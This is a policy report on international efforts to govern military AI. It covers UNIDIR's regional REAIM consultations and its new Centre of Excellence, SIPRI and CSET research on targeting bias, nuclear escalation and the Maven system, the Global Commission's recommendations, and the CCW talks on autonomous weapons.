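| Europe and North America | Geneva and online | 5 June | France |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad | 17-18 June | Pakistan |
| Africa | Nairobi | 27-28 August | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online | 8-9 December | Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands |

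UNIDIR facilitated five regional consultations as "knowledge partner". South Korea and Spain paid for the resulting study, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), and Afina attended all five meetings. The study describes discussions among governments, companies, campaign groups, universities, and regional and international organisations. The United States and Canada took part in the consultation for Europe and North America, while Mexico joined the Latin American one.

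Government representatives explained their national priorities and policies, discussed why they had or had not endorsed the earlier summit documents, and proposed subjects for the next summit. This let the hosts hear objections before they wrote another text, although support still fell at that summit.

The regions differed most clearly over what counts as military. The Latin American and Caribbean meetings in both years also covered law enforcement, border security and organised crime, because of the region's security problems. A government there may care more about rules for border surveillance than rules for choosing targets in a war. Local conditions also affect how well a system works. Persi Paoli and colleagues point out that software trained elsewhere may mistake people for a threat in places where carrying a weapon is socially accepted.

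Regions and states also differed in their legal traditions, perceived threats and technical capacity. Some participants came from countries with few AI specialists, little data and weak infrastructure. These countries may need help assessing foreign suppliers' products more urgently than advice on designing their own.

Despite these differences, Afina found more agreement in 2025 than in 2024. Participants in all regions worried about armed groups acquiring AI, unintended escalation (including between nuclear-armed states), the combination of AI with cyber operations, and insecure supply chains. In 2024 governments generally acknowledged that the private sector was important, but a year later participants described it as decisive, because firms choose the design, handle the data, test the systems and often maintain them after the sale.

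### The tabletop exercise

Participants in the 2024 consultations had asked for a practical exercise, so UNIDIR ran one at each consultation in 2025. UNIDIR gave participants a fictional scenario and asked them to apply the principles of responsible AI to it.

In the first part, they considered buying three kinds of system: AI for electronic warfare, swarms of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and decision support for commanders. They had to choose which assurance measures mattered most for each. For a decision-support system, for example, a buyer might ask for proof that operators can understand its display. In the second part, they discussed how to respond to an incident, manage the resulting crisis and reduce the risk of another.

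UNIDIR recorded the choices and compared them across regions and types of system. The choices are more informative than a general discussion, because participants had to set priorities instead of agreeing that every safeguard was important. But the participants were volunteers making an imaginary purchase, and a defence ministry with a fixed budget and a war nearby might choose differently.

According to Afina, the exercise showed how much accountability depends on practical details such as the user interface, purchasing rules and documentation. If a supplier keeps no record of how it trained a system, for example, investigators will struggle to explain a mistaken attack.

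### What the consultations recommended

The participants' main recommendation was to put existing principles into practice. They wanted tools and guidance covering the whole life of a system, more regular discussions with companies, and help for countries with less expertise. They also wanted neutral channels for governments and companies to build trust.

Participants also recommended that REAIM adopt a clear strategy, strengthen its links with the UN and regional bodies, and preserve its institutional memory. Preserving that memory is difficult because the summit series has no secretariat, so each new host has to learn from the previous one. UNIDIR's staff are among the few people who have worked on the process throughout.

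A UNIDIR study found that many states preferred the UN to outside initiatives for negotiations between governments, and participants warned REAIM against competing with it. Two REAIM governments paid for the study, so the publication of this finding is good evidence that the funders did not control its conclusions. Like UNODA's summary of states' views, the study mostly leaves the speakers anonymous, so readers cannot tell which governments wanted REAIM to continue in a smaller role.

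### At the summit in A Coruña

UNIDIR launched Afina's study at the summit in February 2026, too late for most delegations to use it in preparing the summit document. But the host governments had convened the consultations themselves and did not need to wait for the study.

According to UNIDIR, it had advised the Dutch, South Korean and Spanish hosts since well before the first summit in 2023. In A Coruña, it also ran several sessions on putting principles into practice and presented the industry framework with the UN human rights office. Before presenting the framework, the two bodies held a closed meeting with companies under the Chatham House rule. The companies discussed how customers might misuse their products, where testing was inadequate, and whether guidelines would help. Firms may speak more openly about such problems in private, but outsiders cannot check what they admitted or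 promised.

Geiss told the high-level plenary that REAIM was at a turning point. He argued that, as UN talks on military AI expanded, future work needed to be coherent and make good use of limited resources. On the sidelines, he met Kenya's defence minister, Soipan Tuya. UNIDIR staff also discussed confidence-building measures with researchers from Tsinghua University, which runs an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. UNIDIR could therefore use the summit to keep in touch with experts close to that dialogue.

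### The Global Conferences on AI, Security and Ethics

UNIDIR held its first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva in March 2025. It drew more than 500 people in person and another 6,000 online, the institute's largest audience to date. Researchers of 53 nationalities submitted more than 245 proposals for presentations. UNIDIR wanted to bring together people concerned with law and international norms and people concerned with technical design, who often worked separately.

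The conference took place a few weeks before the deadline for submitting views to the Secretary-General. UNIDIR (2026) calls this timely because participants could first exchange and consolidate their views. Researchers and campaign groups may have benefited most, since they could compare arguments with government officials and engineers.

The second conference, on 18 and 19 June 2026, began the day after the UN's informal exchanges ended, so diplomats who had travelled to Geneva for the exchanges could stay for it. The first day covered technical subjects, including biased algorithms, testing, and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The second day covered military applications, resilience and human factors, according to Digital Watch's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2026* (2026). Other sessions covered the role of investors, cooperation between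 governments and companies, and how AI affects existing disarmament agreements.

UNIDIR prepared for the conference with webinars and a series of short policy notes. It also held an inter-faith discussion on 12 June about human dignity, responsibility and trust, as Digital Watch's *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026) describes. The conference programme included technology demonstrations and poster presentations, which formal UN meetings rarely have time for. Participants could not adopt decisions, but they could examine in detail questions that delegates had covered briefly earlier in the week, such as how to test a system that changes after an update.

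### The Centre of Excellence

UNIDIR opened its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June 2026, the last day of the informal exchanges. The centre is meant to be a permanent base for all of the institute's work on AI and security. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), Geiss explains that many organisations already work on AI governance, but their efforts are not well connected. Geiss wants better coordination between them rather than a single set of rules for everything.

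The centre does research, holds meetings and offers practical help. It covers cyber attacks, disinformation, peacekeeping and weapons of mass destruction as well as the armed forces. Persi Paoli lists agentic AI and the spread of dangerous capabilities among the first research topics. The planned practical help includes guidance for national strategies and a lexicon of AI security terms. The lexicon could help with the differences in vocabulary that UNODA's panellists had discussed a month earlier.

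The centre also hopes to borrow testing and risk-management methods from civilian AI, where many of the most advanced practices are emerging. This could save defence ministries time, but they would have to adapt the methods to enemies who try to make a system fail.

UNIDIR manages the centre, and most of the staff come from its Security and Technology Programme. An advisory council provides expertise, and a wider forum is open to governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. So far the centre is largely a new structure for existing work, with the June conference as its first major event. A permanent structure could still help if it keeps records, contacts and specialists together when individual projects end.

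Switzerland and Pakistan co-hosted a briefing with UNIDIR before the launch (UNIDIR, 2026). The invitation to the evening reception listed the Swiss state secretary, Alexandre Fasel, and representatives of unnamed "founding partners" as speakers (UNIDIR, 2026). The United Nations report on the trustees' meetings links the launch to growing demand for UNIDIR's work in 2026.

The centre's budget and funding sources are less clear. The director's report to the United Nations lists $1.2 million from the Foundation for the Adaptation of International Geneva in the first quarter of 2026. The amount and timing would fit a new centre in the city, but the accounts do not give the grant's purpose. Permanent staff need money every year, so a large initial grant would not guarantee the centre's long-term funding.

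UNIDIR presents the centre as a neutral place where discussions can continue between summits and UN meetings. Just Security agrees that the centre could provide a stable home for expertise in Geneva before and after states create a new UN process. But it adds that the centre cannot replace talks between governments.

### Can UNIDIR serve both the UN and REAIM?

UNIDIR describes its work as independent and neutral. It supplies research to UN talks that include Russia, and it also advises the hosts of the REAIM summits, to which Russia is not invited. At the June 2026 exchanges Russia called REAIM "destructive", according to Just Security, and accused its organisers of imposing ready-made solutions on other countries.

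If UNIDIR staff propose principles of responsible AI to a UN working group, Russia could object that they developed these ideas in meetings it was excluded from. In a body that works by consensus, Russia's distrust of UNIDIR could then become another obstacle to agreement. Other governments might also have doubts, since Mexico and others dispute the term "responsible use".

The three countries that have hosted REAIM summits gave UNIDIR about $1.6 million in 2025, roughly a seventh of its voluntary contributions. Much of this may have gone to work unrelated to REAIM, but South Korea and Spain directly funded the study of the REAIM consultations. A critic could therefore reasonably ask whether UNIDIR would tell these funders that the summits were no longer worth holding.

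Supporters of the arrangement answer that the summits and the UN do different jobs. According to Just Security, the sponsors are likely to argue that REAIM complements a universal process by bringing in companies and other outsiders. UNIDIR's participation may help keep the two consistent, because the same researchers know what governments have said in both. Geiss's call in A Coruña for coherence and the consultation report's warning against competing with the UN support this view.

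UNIDIR's contacts with both Russia and REAIM are also an advantage. It has a Russian trustee, and Ural Federal University belongs to its research network. In 2026 the trustees praised its involvement in the REAIM summit and in a non-proliferation conference in Moscow. Russia gave UNIDIR $100,000 in 2025 and again in early 2026, so its anger at REAIM has not led it to abandon the institute. But Russia may value UNIDIR's work on nuclear weapons or outer space and still reject its advice on AI.

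The strain is therefore more a risk than a proven loss of trust. UNIDIR could reduce it by giving UN talks the same support as the summits, and by publishing who funds and who attends each project. If the planned integration with UNODA from 2028 reduces UNIDIR's autonomy enough to make it look like part of the Secretariat, Russia would have a stronger objection to UNIDIR working for a summit that excludes a UN member.

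## What do SIPRI, CSET and expert commissions contribute?

SIPRI, CSET and the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM) work outside the UN, so unlike UNIDIR, they do not have to keep the trust of every member state. SIPRI writes mainly for diplomats and lawyers involved in international talks, and CSET mainly for American officials and military officers. GC REAIM wrote one long report for governments, armed forces and companies.

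### SIPRI on bias in targeting systems

SIPRI began its work on military AI by studying autonomous weapons. In 2017 its researchers Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen mapped the autonomous functions of existing weapons, such as navigating and finding targets. The institute has since also studied software that only advises a human commander.

SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo in August 2025, examines how biased targeting software could lead an army to break the law of armed conflict. States had often mentioned bias as a concern but had rarely discussed it in depth.

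Bruun and Bo reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a two-day workshop in Stockholm with 15 people from governments, companies, universities, civil society and the Red Cross. Palantir and OpenAI sent representatives, according to SIPRI. Under the Chatham House rule, the participants discussed hypothetical attacks, some involving autonomous weapons and others involving software that advises on targets or estimates how many civilians an attack might injure.

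By bias, Bruun and Bo mean an unintended tendency to treat certain people unfairly and in a systematic way. A weapon that its makers design to attack one type of enemy tank also favours some objects over others, but it does so on purpose and for a lawful reason. They trace unfair bias to three stages:

- **Society.** Training data reflect existing inequalities. If the data include few people with disabilities, for example, the software may not recognise them.
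- **Development.** Programmers often have to choose a proxy, an indirect sign of something that software cannot measure. Raised arms might serve as a proxy for surrender, but a wounded soldier may be unable to raise them.
- **Use.** A long war changes how people live and move, so the original training data become less accurate. A system that learns from its users may also pick up their prejudices.

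Bias can then harm civilians through two kinds of error, which raise different legal problems:

| Error | Example | Legal rules at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The software mistakes a protected person for a target | It classifies men firing guns at a celebration as enemy fighters | Distinction; the duty to verify targets |
| The software misses someone who is there | It uses phone activity to detect civilians and overlooks people without phones | Proportionality; the duty to take constant care to spare civilians |

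The second error is easy to overlook because the army may have chosen a lawful target. If the software wrongly reports that the street next to an arms depot is empty, the commander may approve an attack that would be unlawful with 30 people there.

Bruun and Bo conclude that nobody can remove bias entirely, but that armies can limit the harm. Developers can use more representative data and test for bias, and commanders can set stricter rules for verifying targets. Bruun and Bo recommend that states train the officials who buy military AI to look for bias, and that states explain what they think the law requires them to do about it.

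The study is useful because it connects a vague worry to particular legal duties. It does not measure how often these errors happen, since the participants discussed hypothetical attacks rather than testing a real system. Measuring that would require test results or records of past attacks, which armies usually keep secret.

SIPRI presented the findings on bias in military AI to two of its main audiences. Bruun and Bo (2025) summarised them for readers of the Red Cross's law and policy blog in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*. According to the invitation, *Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), SIPRI and Germany then held a side event at the First Committee on 27 October 2025. The committee voted on that year's military AI resolution ten days later.

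One of the speakers, Ray Acheson of the monitoring project Reaching Critical Will, found the report helpful but put more emphasis on the technology. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, Acheson (2025) argued that AI amplifies human bias as well as copying it. If so, an army that uses AI could end up more biased than one that relies on human soldiers, and the proposed remedies of better data and checks may not be enough.

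### SIPRI on AI and nuclear escalation

In their work on AI and nuclear weapons, SIPRI's researchers have examined the events that might lead a government to consider a launch. Governments often focus instead on who makes the final decision to launch.

In a 2020 report, SIPRI warned that states could cause accidental escalation by adopting AI too early in nuclear weapons and related systems. SIPRI researcher Lora Saalman thought AI was unlikely to trigger nuclear use by itself, because regional tensions and misread signals would also play a part. The report recommended that states be more open about their AI programmes and adopt confidence-building measures.

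The later SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) covers AI outside nuclear weapon systems. It describes three ways in which such AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. Faster systems leave leaders less time to decide, so they are more likely to misjudge a crisis.
2. A decision-support system recommends action without showing its reasons, which may make a leader more inclined to act.
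3. An autonomous system threatens a country's second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

The third danger can arise even if no one uses the system. If one country builds underwater drones that can find and follow another's missile submarines, the second country may fear losing those submarines at the start of a war and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons early.

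The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would prevent a machine from launching a missile, but these arguments show that it would do little about the information that reaches the president. A president could make the launch decision personally and still rely on a false warning from conventional military software.

In an October 2025 report on governing AI in nuclear systems, SIPRI found that states generally agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on what it means or how to put it into practice. For example, one government might require a person to approve each step, while another might only require that a person can stop an automated process.

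SIPRI can discuss these questions with people from rival countries. It held a two-day workshop in Stockholm on AI and nuclear escalation, where diplomats and experts worked through three scenarios. SIPRI says the participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. Such a meeting cannot commit a government to anything, but it lets officials and experts from hostile states compare how they would interpret the same event. The REAIM summits exclude Russia, and the United States did not attend the June 2026 exchanges, so neither brought all the major nuclear powers together.

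### SIPRI's yearbook

SIPRI's yearbook chapter on AI gives diplomats and researchers an annual account of what governments did and why. Unlike UNODA's summary of national views, it names the states behind many of the positions it describes, so diplomats can find out who opposes a proposal without reading dozens of statements.

SIPRI researchers can also question governments' motives. Bruun and colleagues write that arguments over how to define autonomous weapons seem technical but reflect "vested interests" in how broad the talks should be. They suggest that the change of administration in Washington and rising geopolitical tension help explain why the United States and Israel voted against a 2025 resolution on those weapons. A year earlier, the United States had supported a similar text and Israel had abstained.

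These explanations are plausible but inferred from public behaviour. The chapter also covers civilian AI, including the new UN scientific panel and policies in China, the United States and the European Union. This makes it a useful record of connections between subjects the UN handles separately.

### SIPRI and UNODA's project for civilian developers

SIPRI and UNODA have also worked together on civilian AI, which can be misused. For example, someone could use drug-discovery software to look for poisons. The General Assembly's resolutions on military AI do not cover civilian uses, and many engineers have little contact with disarmament experts.

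Between 2022 and 2025, the two organisations ran an EU-funded project to teach AI developers about such risks. It included activities for science and engineering students. In July 2025 they published UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), which explains how decisions about research and its release can make misuse easier or harder. UNODA intends it for individual readers and for teachers who want to add the subject to their courses.

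The project's final report, which SIPRI (2025) published in November, examines how responsible innovation could reduce the risks. Its authors take sole responsibility for their views, so neither UNODA nor the European Union has to defend every recommendation. This gives the researchers some freedom, and the UN's involvement helps them reach a wider audience.

Training can make a developer think about misuse before releasing a model. It is less useful when the developer's employer wants to sell the model anyway, or when someone deliberately misuses it. The project therefore complements rules on exports or model releases but cannot replace them.

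### CSET's advice to military commanders

CSET studies many of the same systems as SIPRI but asks different questions. Bruun and Bo asked whether an army could lawfully use a biased system, while CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025) mainly examines when a commander can rely on a decision-support system.

Its researchers reviewed recently proposed uses of these systems and developed a three-part framework covering a system's scope, its data, and how people work with it.

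Scope matters because a system may fail in conditions that differ from its training data. The type of prediction also matters, because software can use the laws of physics to calculate where a shell will land, but no comparable laws determine whether an enemy general will retreat. CSET warns that some uncertainty about human behaviour will remain however much data an army collects.

Military data also have particular weaknesses. Wars are rare and differ from one another, so there are few examples to learn from. Enemies hide their forces and plant false information, and sensors cover some areas better than others. A confident estimate may therefore rest on very little evidence.

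CSET is especially cautious about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. These can produce false statements that sound confident, along with made-up reasons for them, which makes a bad recommendation more persuasive. A tired officer under pressure may accept an answer they would normally question.

CSET recommends that commanders:

- decide in advance when and where their units may use a system
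- train its operators, and examine those involved in lethal operations
- certify units regularly
- appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit
- record errors and harm, as armed forces already do for other accidents

An army can adopt these measures without waiting for an international agreement. But CSET assumes that commanders will use decision-support systems and concentrates on reducing the risks. It does not try to settle whether states should prohibit some uses, which is one of the main disputes at the UN.

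### CSET's case study of Maven

CSET also had unusually close access to a military programme. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, which US forces later used in the 2026 war with Iran. Probasco wanted to find out why the project had succeeded and whether the Pentagon could repeat it.

Between June 2023 and February 2024, Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors. They also watched a development exercise. The corps used a series of these exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, to practise finding and attacking targets, first in simulations and later with live weapons.

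Maven combines data from satellites and other sensors and highlights objects that may be targets. Soldiers then choose targets and request approval through the chain of command. Without Maven, staff had to do much of this work by hand.

The most striking result concerns staffing. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco credits several causes besides the software:

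- Senior officials protected the project and gave it money.
- Its leaders understood military operations, AI and government contracts.
- Soldiers and engineers worked together in 90-day cycles of development and testing.
- At least 21 companies took part, and the army could replace those whose products did not work well.

In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and the developers quickly improved it. This is an example of what UN texts mean by managing a system throughout its life cycle.

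The comparison with 2003 measures efficiency but does not show whether Maven selected targets more accurately or reduced civilian deaths, and many interviewees had helped to build or use the system. Army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to attack or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to dismiss an obvious error, but it leaves little time to investigate who is inside a building.

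In *Beyond Targeting*, published by CSET two years later, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) looked for other military tasks that similar software could speed up. They examined ammunition supply, because artillery units that find targets faster also run out of shells faster, and the planning of air operations, which normally takes 72 hours. In both cases they thought the main obstacle was access to data, much of which individual units kept in spreadsheets and presentation slides.

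They recommended making these data available and using the new tools in command centres during real operations so that engineers could learn from the results. This fits CSET's practical approach but is risky, because mistakes in an operation have consequences that mistakes in an exercise do not. The authors also discuss the risks, although their main aim is to help the US military adopt AI responsibly and more quickly.

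### Who uses CSET's work?

CSET writes about American units, budgets and regulations, and addresses many of its recommendations to the Pentagon. *MIT Technology Review* featured one of its reports in an article on the US military's use of generative AI (CSET, *Phase two of military AI has arrived*, 2025).

CSET also translates Chinese documents on technology and military affairs into English, so American officials can read them directly instead of relying on summaries. CSET's *China's AI warpath* (2025) reports Probasco's comments on how China's armed forces draw on commercial technology and research institutes for battlefield planning, cyber operations and intelligence. Published documents can show what Chinese officers want or discuss, but they are weaker evidence of what their forces can do.

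There is little evidence that UN bodies or the REAIM summits use CSET's work. UNIDIR's 2025 road map does not cite it, though the road map cites almost nothing from outside UNIDIR. The clearest example of CSET's work being used is GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The report cites two CSET papers on AI incident reporting, by Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, to support its proposals for reporting systems and a shared record of incidents. It also cites two journal articles that CSET's Lauren Kahn wrote with Michael Horowitz, a member of the commission.

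CSET proposed a responsible AI officer within each military unit. The A Coruña summit similarly recommended that governments appoint a responsible AI official, but its document describes a national contact point. The resemblance is not good evidence that the summit borrowed the idea from CSET, because armed forces already had similar posts for safety.

### GC REAIM's members and sponsors

GC REAIM was a temporary commission that dealt only with military AI. The Dutch foreign ministry launched it at the first REAIM summit to connect groups that usually discussed the subject separately. The ministry asked The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, to run the secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired the commission.

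Yun worked with 17 other commissioners and 31 expert advisers. The commissioners included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, and Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Yi Zeng from China and Balaraman Ravindran from India also took part, although neither government endorsed the A Coruña document. The advisers included Afina and Persi Paoli of UNIDIR and Boulanin of SIPRI, so the commission drew on many of the same people as the UN talks.

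From July 2024, the commission met in North America, East Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and Europe, but it listed no meeting in Latin America. It also invited comments on drafts of its report, and ministries from Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain and the United Kingdom replied. All six countries had hosted or co-hosted a REAIM summit or were about to. The commission's membership was much broader than the group of governments that commented.

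### The argument of "Responsible by Design"

The commission published its report in September 2025. The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, announced it at the Security Council's debate on AI, which South Korea chaired. Bruun and colleagues point out that the announcement kept the REAIM process visible after the organisers had postponed the third summit.

In its report, GC REAIM mainly argues that people must build legal and ethical responsibility into a system from the start. By the time a commander sees a suggested target, engineers have chosen the data, the measure of success and the information on the screen. The commander can reject the suggestion but cannot correct these choices during an attack. GC REAIM therefore wants developers, buyers and military organisations to share responsibility for them.

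Some of the commission's proposals are technical. An "envelope" would keep a system within limits that people set in advance. Another technique would show operators evidence against the system's conclusion, which could help them challenge it. The commission also wants records of the data, software changes and human decisions.

It finds little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, a benefit that UNIDIR's road map describes as possible. It describes humanitarian tasks, such as finding safe routes for civilians, as more promising.

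The commission made five core recommendations:

1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, "at a legally binding level", to keep decisions on using nuclear weapons under human control.
3. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, with proper training and testing.
4. Establish a permanent dialogue between governments, companies and civil society.
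5. Create an international network of experts to advise states and share knowledge.

The commission's nuclear recommendation is not entirely clear. It calls for a legally binding agreement, but then says that states could pursue these commitments through either national policy declarations or an international agreement. A national declaration is usually easier to make, but a later government can usually withdraw it. Nuclear-armed states could therefore accept the idea without accepting a treaty.

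The commission suggested building the permanent dialogue on a yearly REAIM meeting and perhaps later placing the process within the UN. REAIM summits have not been yearly. The A Coruña summit took place 17 months after Seoul, and the Nairobi summit is due 14 months after A Coruña.

None of the five core recommendations includes a ban on autonomous weapons. The commission included both a campaigner against such weapons and a former Pentagon official, so it would probably have struggled to agree on one. But the report leaves room for stricter rules and lists a framework convention on military AI among the options for states.

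### An incidents agreement for military AI

One of GC REAIM's more specific proposals is a legally binding agreement to prevent accidents with military AI in peacetime. The model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. After a series of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for how their forces should behave near each other. The commission attributes that agreement's success to its narrow purpose, since both sides wanted to avoid an accidental war.

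A similar agreement could appeal to rivals that reject general limits on military AI, because they would not have to agree on what "responsible" AI means or give up a type of weapon. States could promise that their systems would behave predictably during peacetime encounters and could share some information about them.

Checking compliance would be harder than it was in 1972. A captain can see whether another ship comes too close, but if a drone suddenly turns towards the captain's ship, the captain cannot tell whether its software failed, its operator ordered the turn or someone interfered with its signal. An agreement about drones' observable behaviour, such as the distance they must keep, would be easier to verify than one about their software.

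The commission's evidence comes mainly from research, expert papers and consultations. Its report has 280 footnotes and draws on a much wider range of work than UNIDIR's road map, but neither document includes trials of the measures it recommends.

### Independence, access and funding

Outside experts can name governments and weapons, which the Secretary-General avoided doing in his 2025 report. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems, Ukraine's Delta and the US system Maven. They also list the 2015 US airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, among commanders' mistakes.

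However, CSET names the Israeli systems as examples of how armed forces have adopted AI, without judging particular attacks. Yun's foreword to the GC REAIM report refers only to "recent conflicts in Europe and the Middle East". Campaign groups are usually more willing to accuse a government of wrongdoing, but that government may then be less willing to talk to them.

Funding also affects what outside bodies study and whom they try to reach:

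| | SIPRI | CSET | GC REAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Swedish government grant; other governments, the EU and foundations for projects | Mostly philanthropic money | Dutch government initiative, with South Korean support |
| Main readers | Diplomats, lawyers and researchers | US officials and officers | Governments, armed forces and companies |
| Useful access | Experts from rival states; AI companies | US soldiers, officials and contractors | Ministries in the countries that host REAIM |
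| Main limitation | Relies on invited experts and public information | Strong focus on the United States | Closely tied to REAIM; no longer active |

SIPRI has a variety of funders, which makes it less dependent on any one project. The European Research Council, for example, funded the *AutoPractices toolkit*, which Denmark's Center for War Studies published with SIPRI. SIPRI's founders believed that impartial analysis could help to calm international tensions, according to its *Annual Review 2025*. This aim suits an institute that wants to bring rivals together, but SIPRI receives a Swedish government grant, and Russia or China may see it as less neutral since Sweden joined NATO in 2024.

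CSET's philanthropic funding gives it some independence from the Pentagon, but it still needs the military's cooperation to study systems such as Maven. Probasco did not identify the people interviewed and left out operational details because US forces were still using the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that secrecy limits what they know about current systems. Readers therefore learn more about how the army organised the project than about how well the system works in combat.

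GC REAIM had the closest ties to a diplomatic process. Its Dutch sponsors wrote a foreword, and its report supports continuing the summits they founded. The commissioners say the report reflects their independent judgement, and HCSS acknowledges criticism that REAIM lacks the UN's inclusiveness and formal legitimacy. Even so, a government that distrusts REAIM has reason to be cautious about the commission's advice on the future of the summits.

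Outside bodies also depend on governments to take up their ideas. GC REAIM sent its views to the UN in 2025 in its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, but UNODA's summary covered only the replies from states. UNODA and UNIDIR can raise a subject with delegations as part of their normal work, while an outside institute often needs an invitation or a government partner, as SIPRI had in Germany.

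GC REAIM has the additional problem that it ended its work when it published its report, according to HCSS. Its members presented the findings in New York the following month and took part in the A Coruña summit in February 2026. But the commission has no programme to update its advice as the technology changes, or to check which governments have followed it.

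## How does this work connect with other UN talks on AI and weapons?

The General Assembly's talks on military AI focus on uses other than autonomous weapons, because the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) already discuss those weapons in Geneva. Other UN forums deal with AI in nuclear command and with civilian AI. Many diplomats and institutes take part in several of these talks, but each forum has its own members, rules and timetable.

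### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The CCW parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Any party can join the group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), campaign groups and states outside the treaty can attend but have no say in its decisions.

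In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. These affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Under the principles, states should also review whether new weapons are legal, assess their risks, and protect them from hacking and theft. The principles ban nothing and don't specify how much control a person needs over a weapon.

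The parties then asked the group for something more concrete. Its 2021 mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). "Instrument" can mean a treaty or a voluntary declaration, so states that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text.

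Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired the group from 2024 to 2026, when it held 30 days of formal meetings. He wrote a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

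The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after some late cuts. The following week, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated the group's progress but was a good enough basis for negotiations.

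### What the draft elements contain

The elements begin by describing the weapons they cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and technical components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report on the adopted documents, the final version keeps the verb "identify" and the idea that the weapon can kill. The states that wanted a narrower description prevailed on both points.

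The description excludes systems when the person who plans or carries out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing, so it normally does not cover AI decision-support systems.

The elements also include measures to help states comply with humanitarian law:

- A responsible human chain of command should control the weapon.
- States should appropriately limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of an operation.
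- Operators should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.
- States should guard against biased data and against operators' tendency to trust a machine too much.
- Responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

Many supporters of a treaty want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The Secretary-General has called for this, and the ICRC would ban weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict and weapons that target people. Such a treaty would prohibit a weapon that kept learning after launch and chose targets its operator could not foresee. A drone that attacked only radars would remain legal, but the treaty might restrict it to a certain area for a few hours.

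The final elements only partly follow this approach. In a working paper summarised by Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC concluded that the group had not agreed on specific prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but is not in the final text. The text keeps the limits on targets, time and area, but as ways of following existing law, and words such as "appropriately" leave each state to judge how strict the limits should be.

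### What the Seventh Review Conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on Saturday 21 November. Russia blocked the opening over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, so they worked informally all week and could not formally review how the convention was operating.

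There were several proposals for the GGE's next mandate. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the CCW committee on the subject, published a draft on 23 October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to move faster. The United States proposed a non-binding document, which states could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratifications.

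| | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven countries | Protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | Protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

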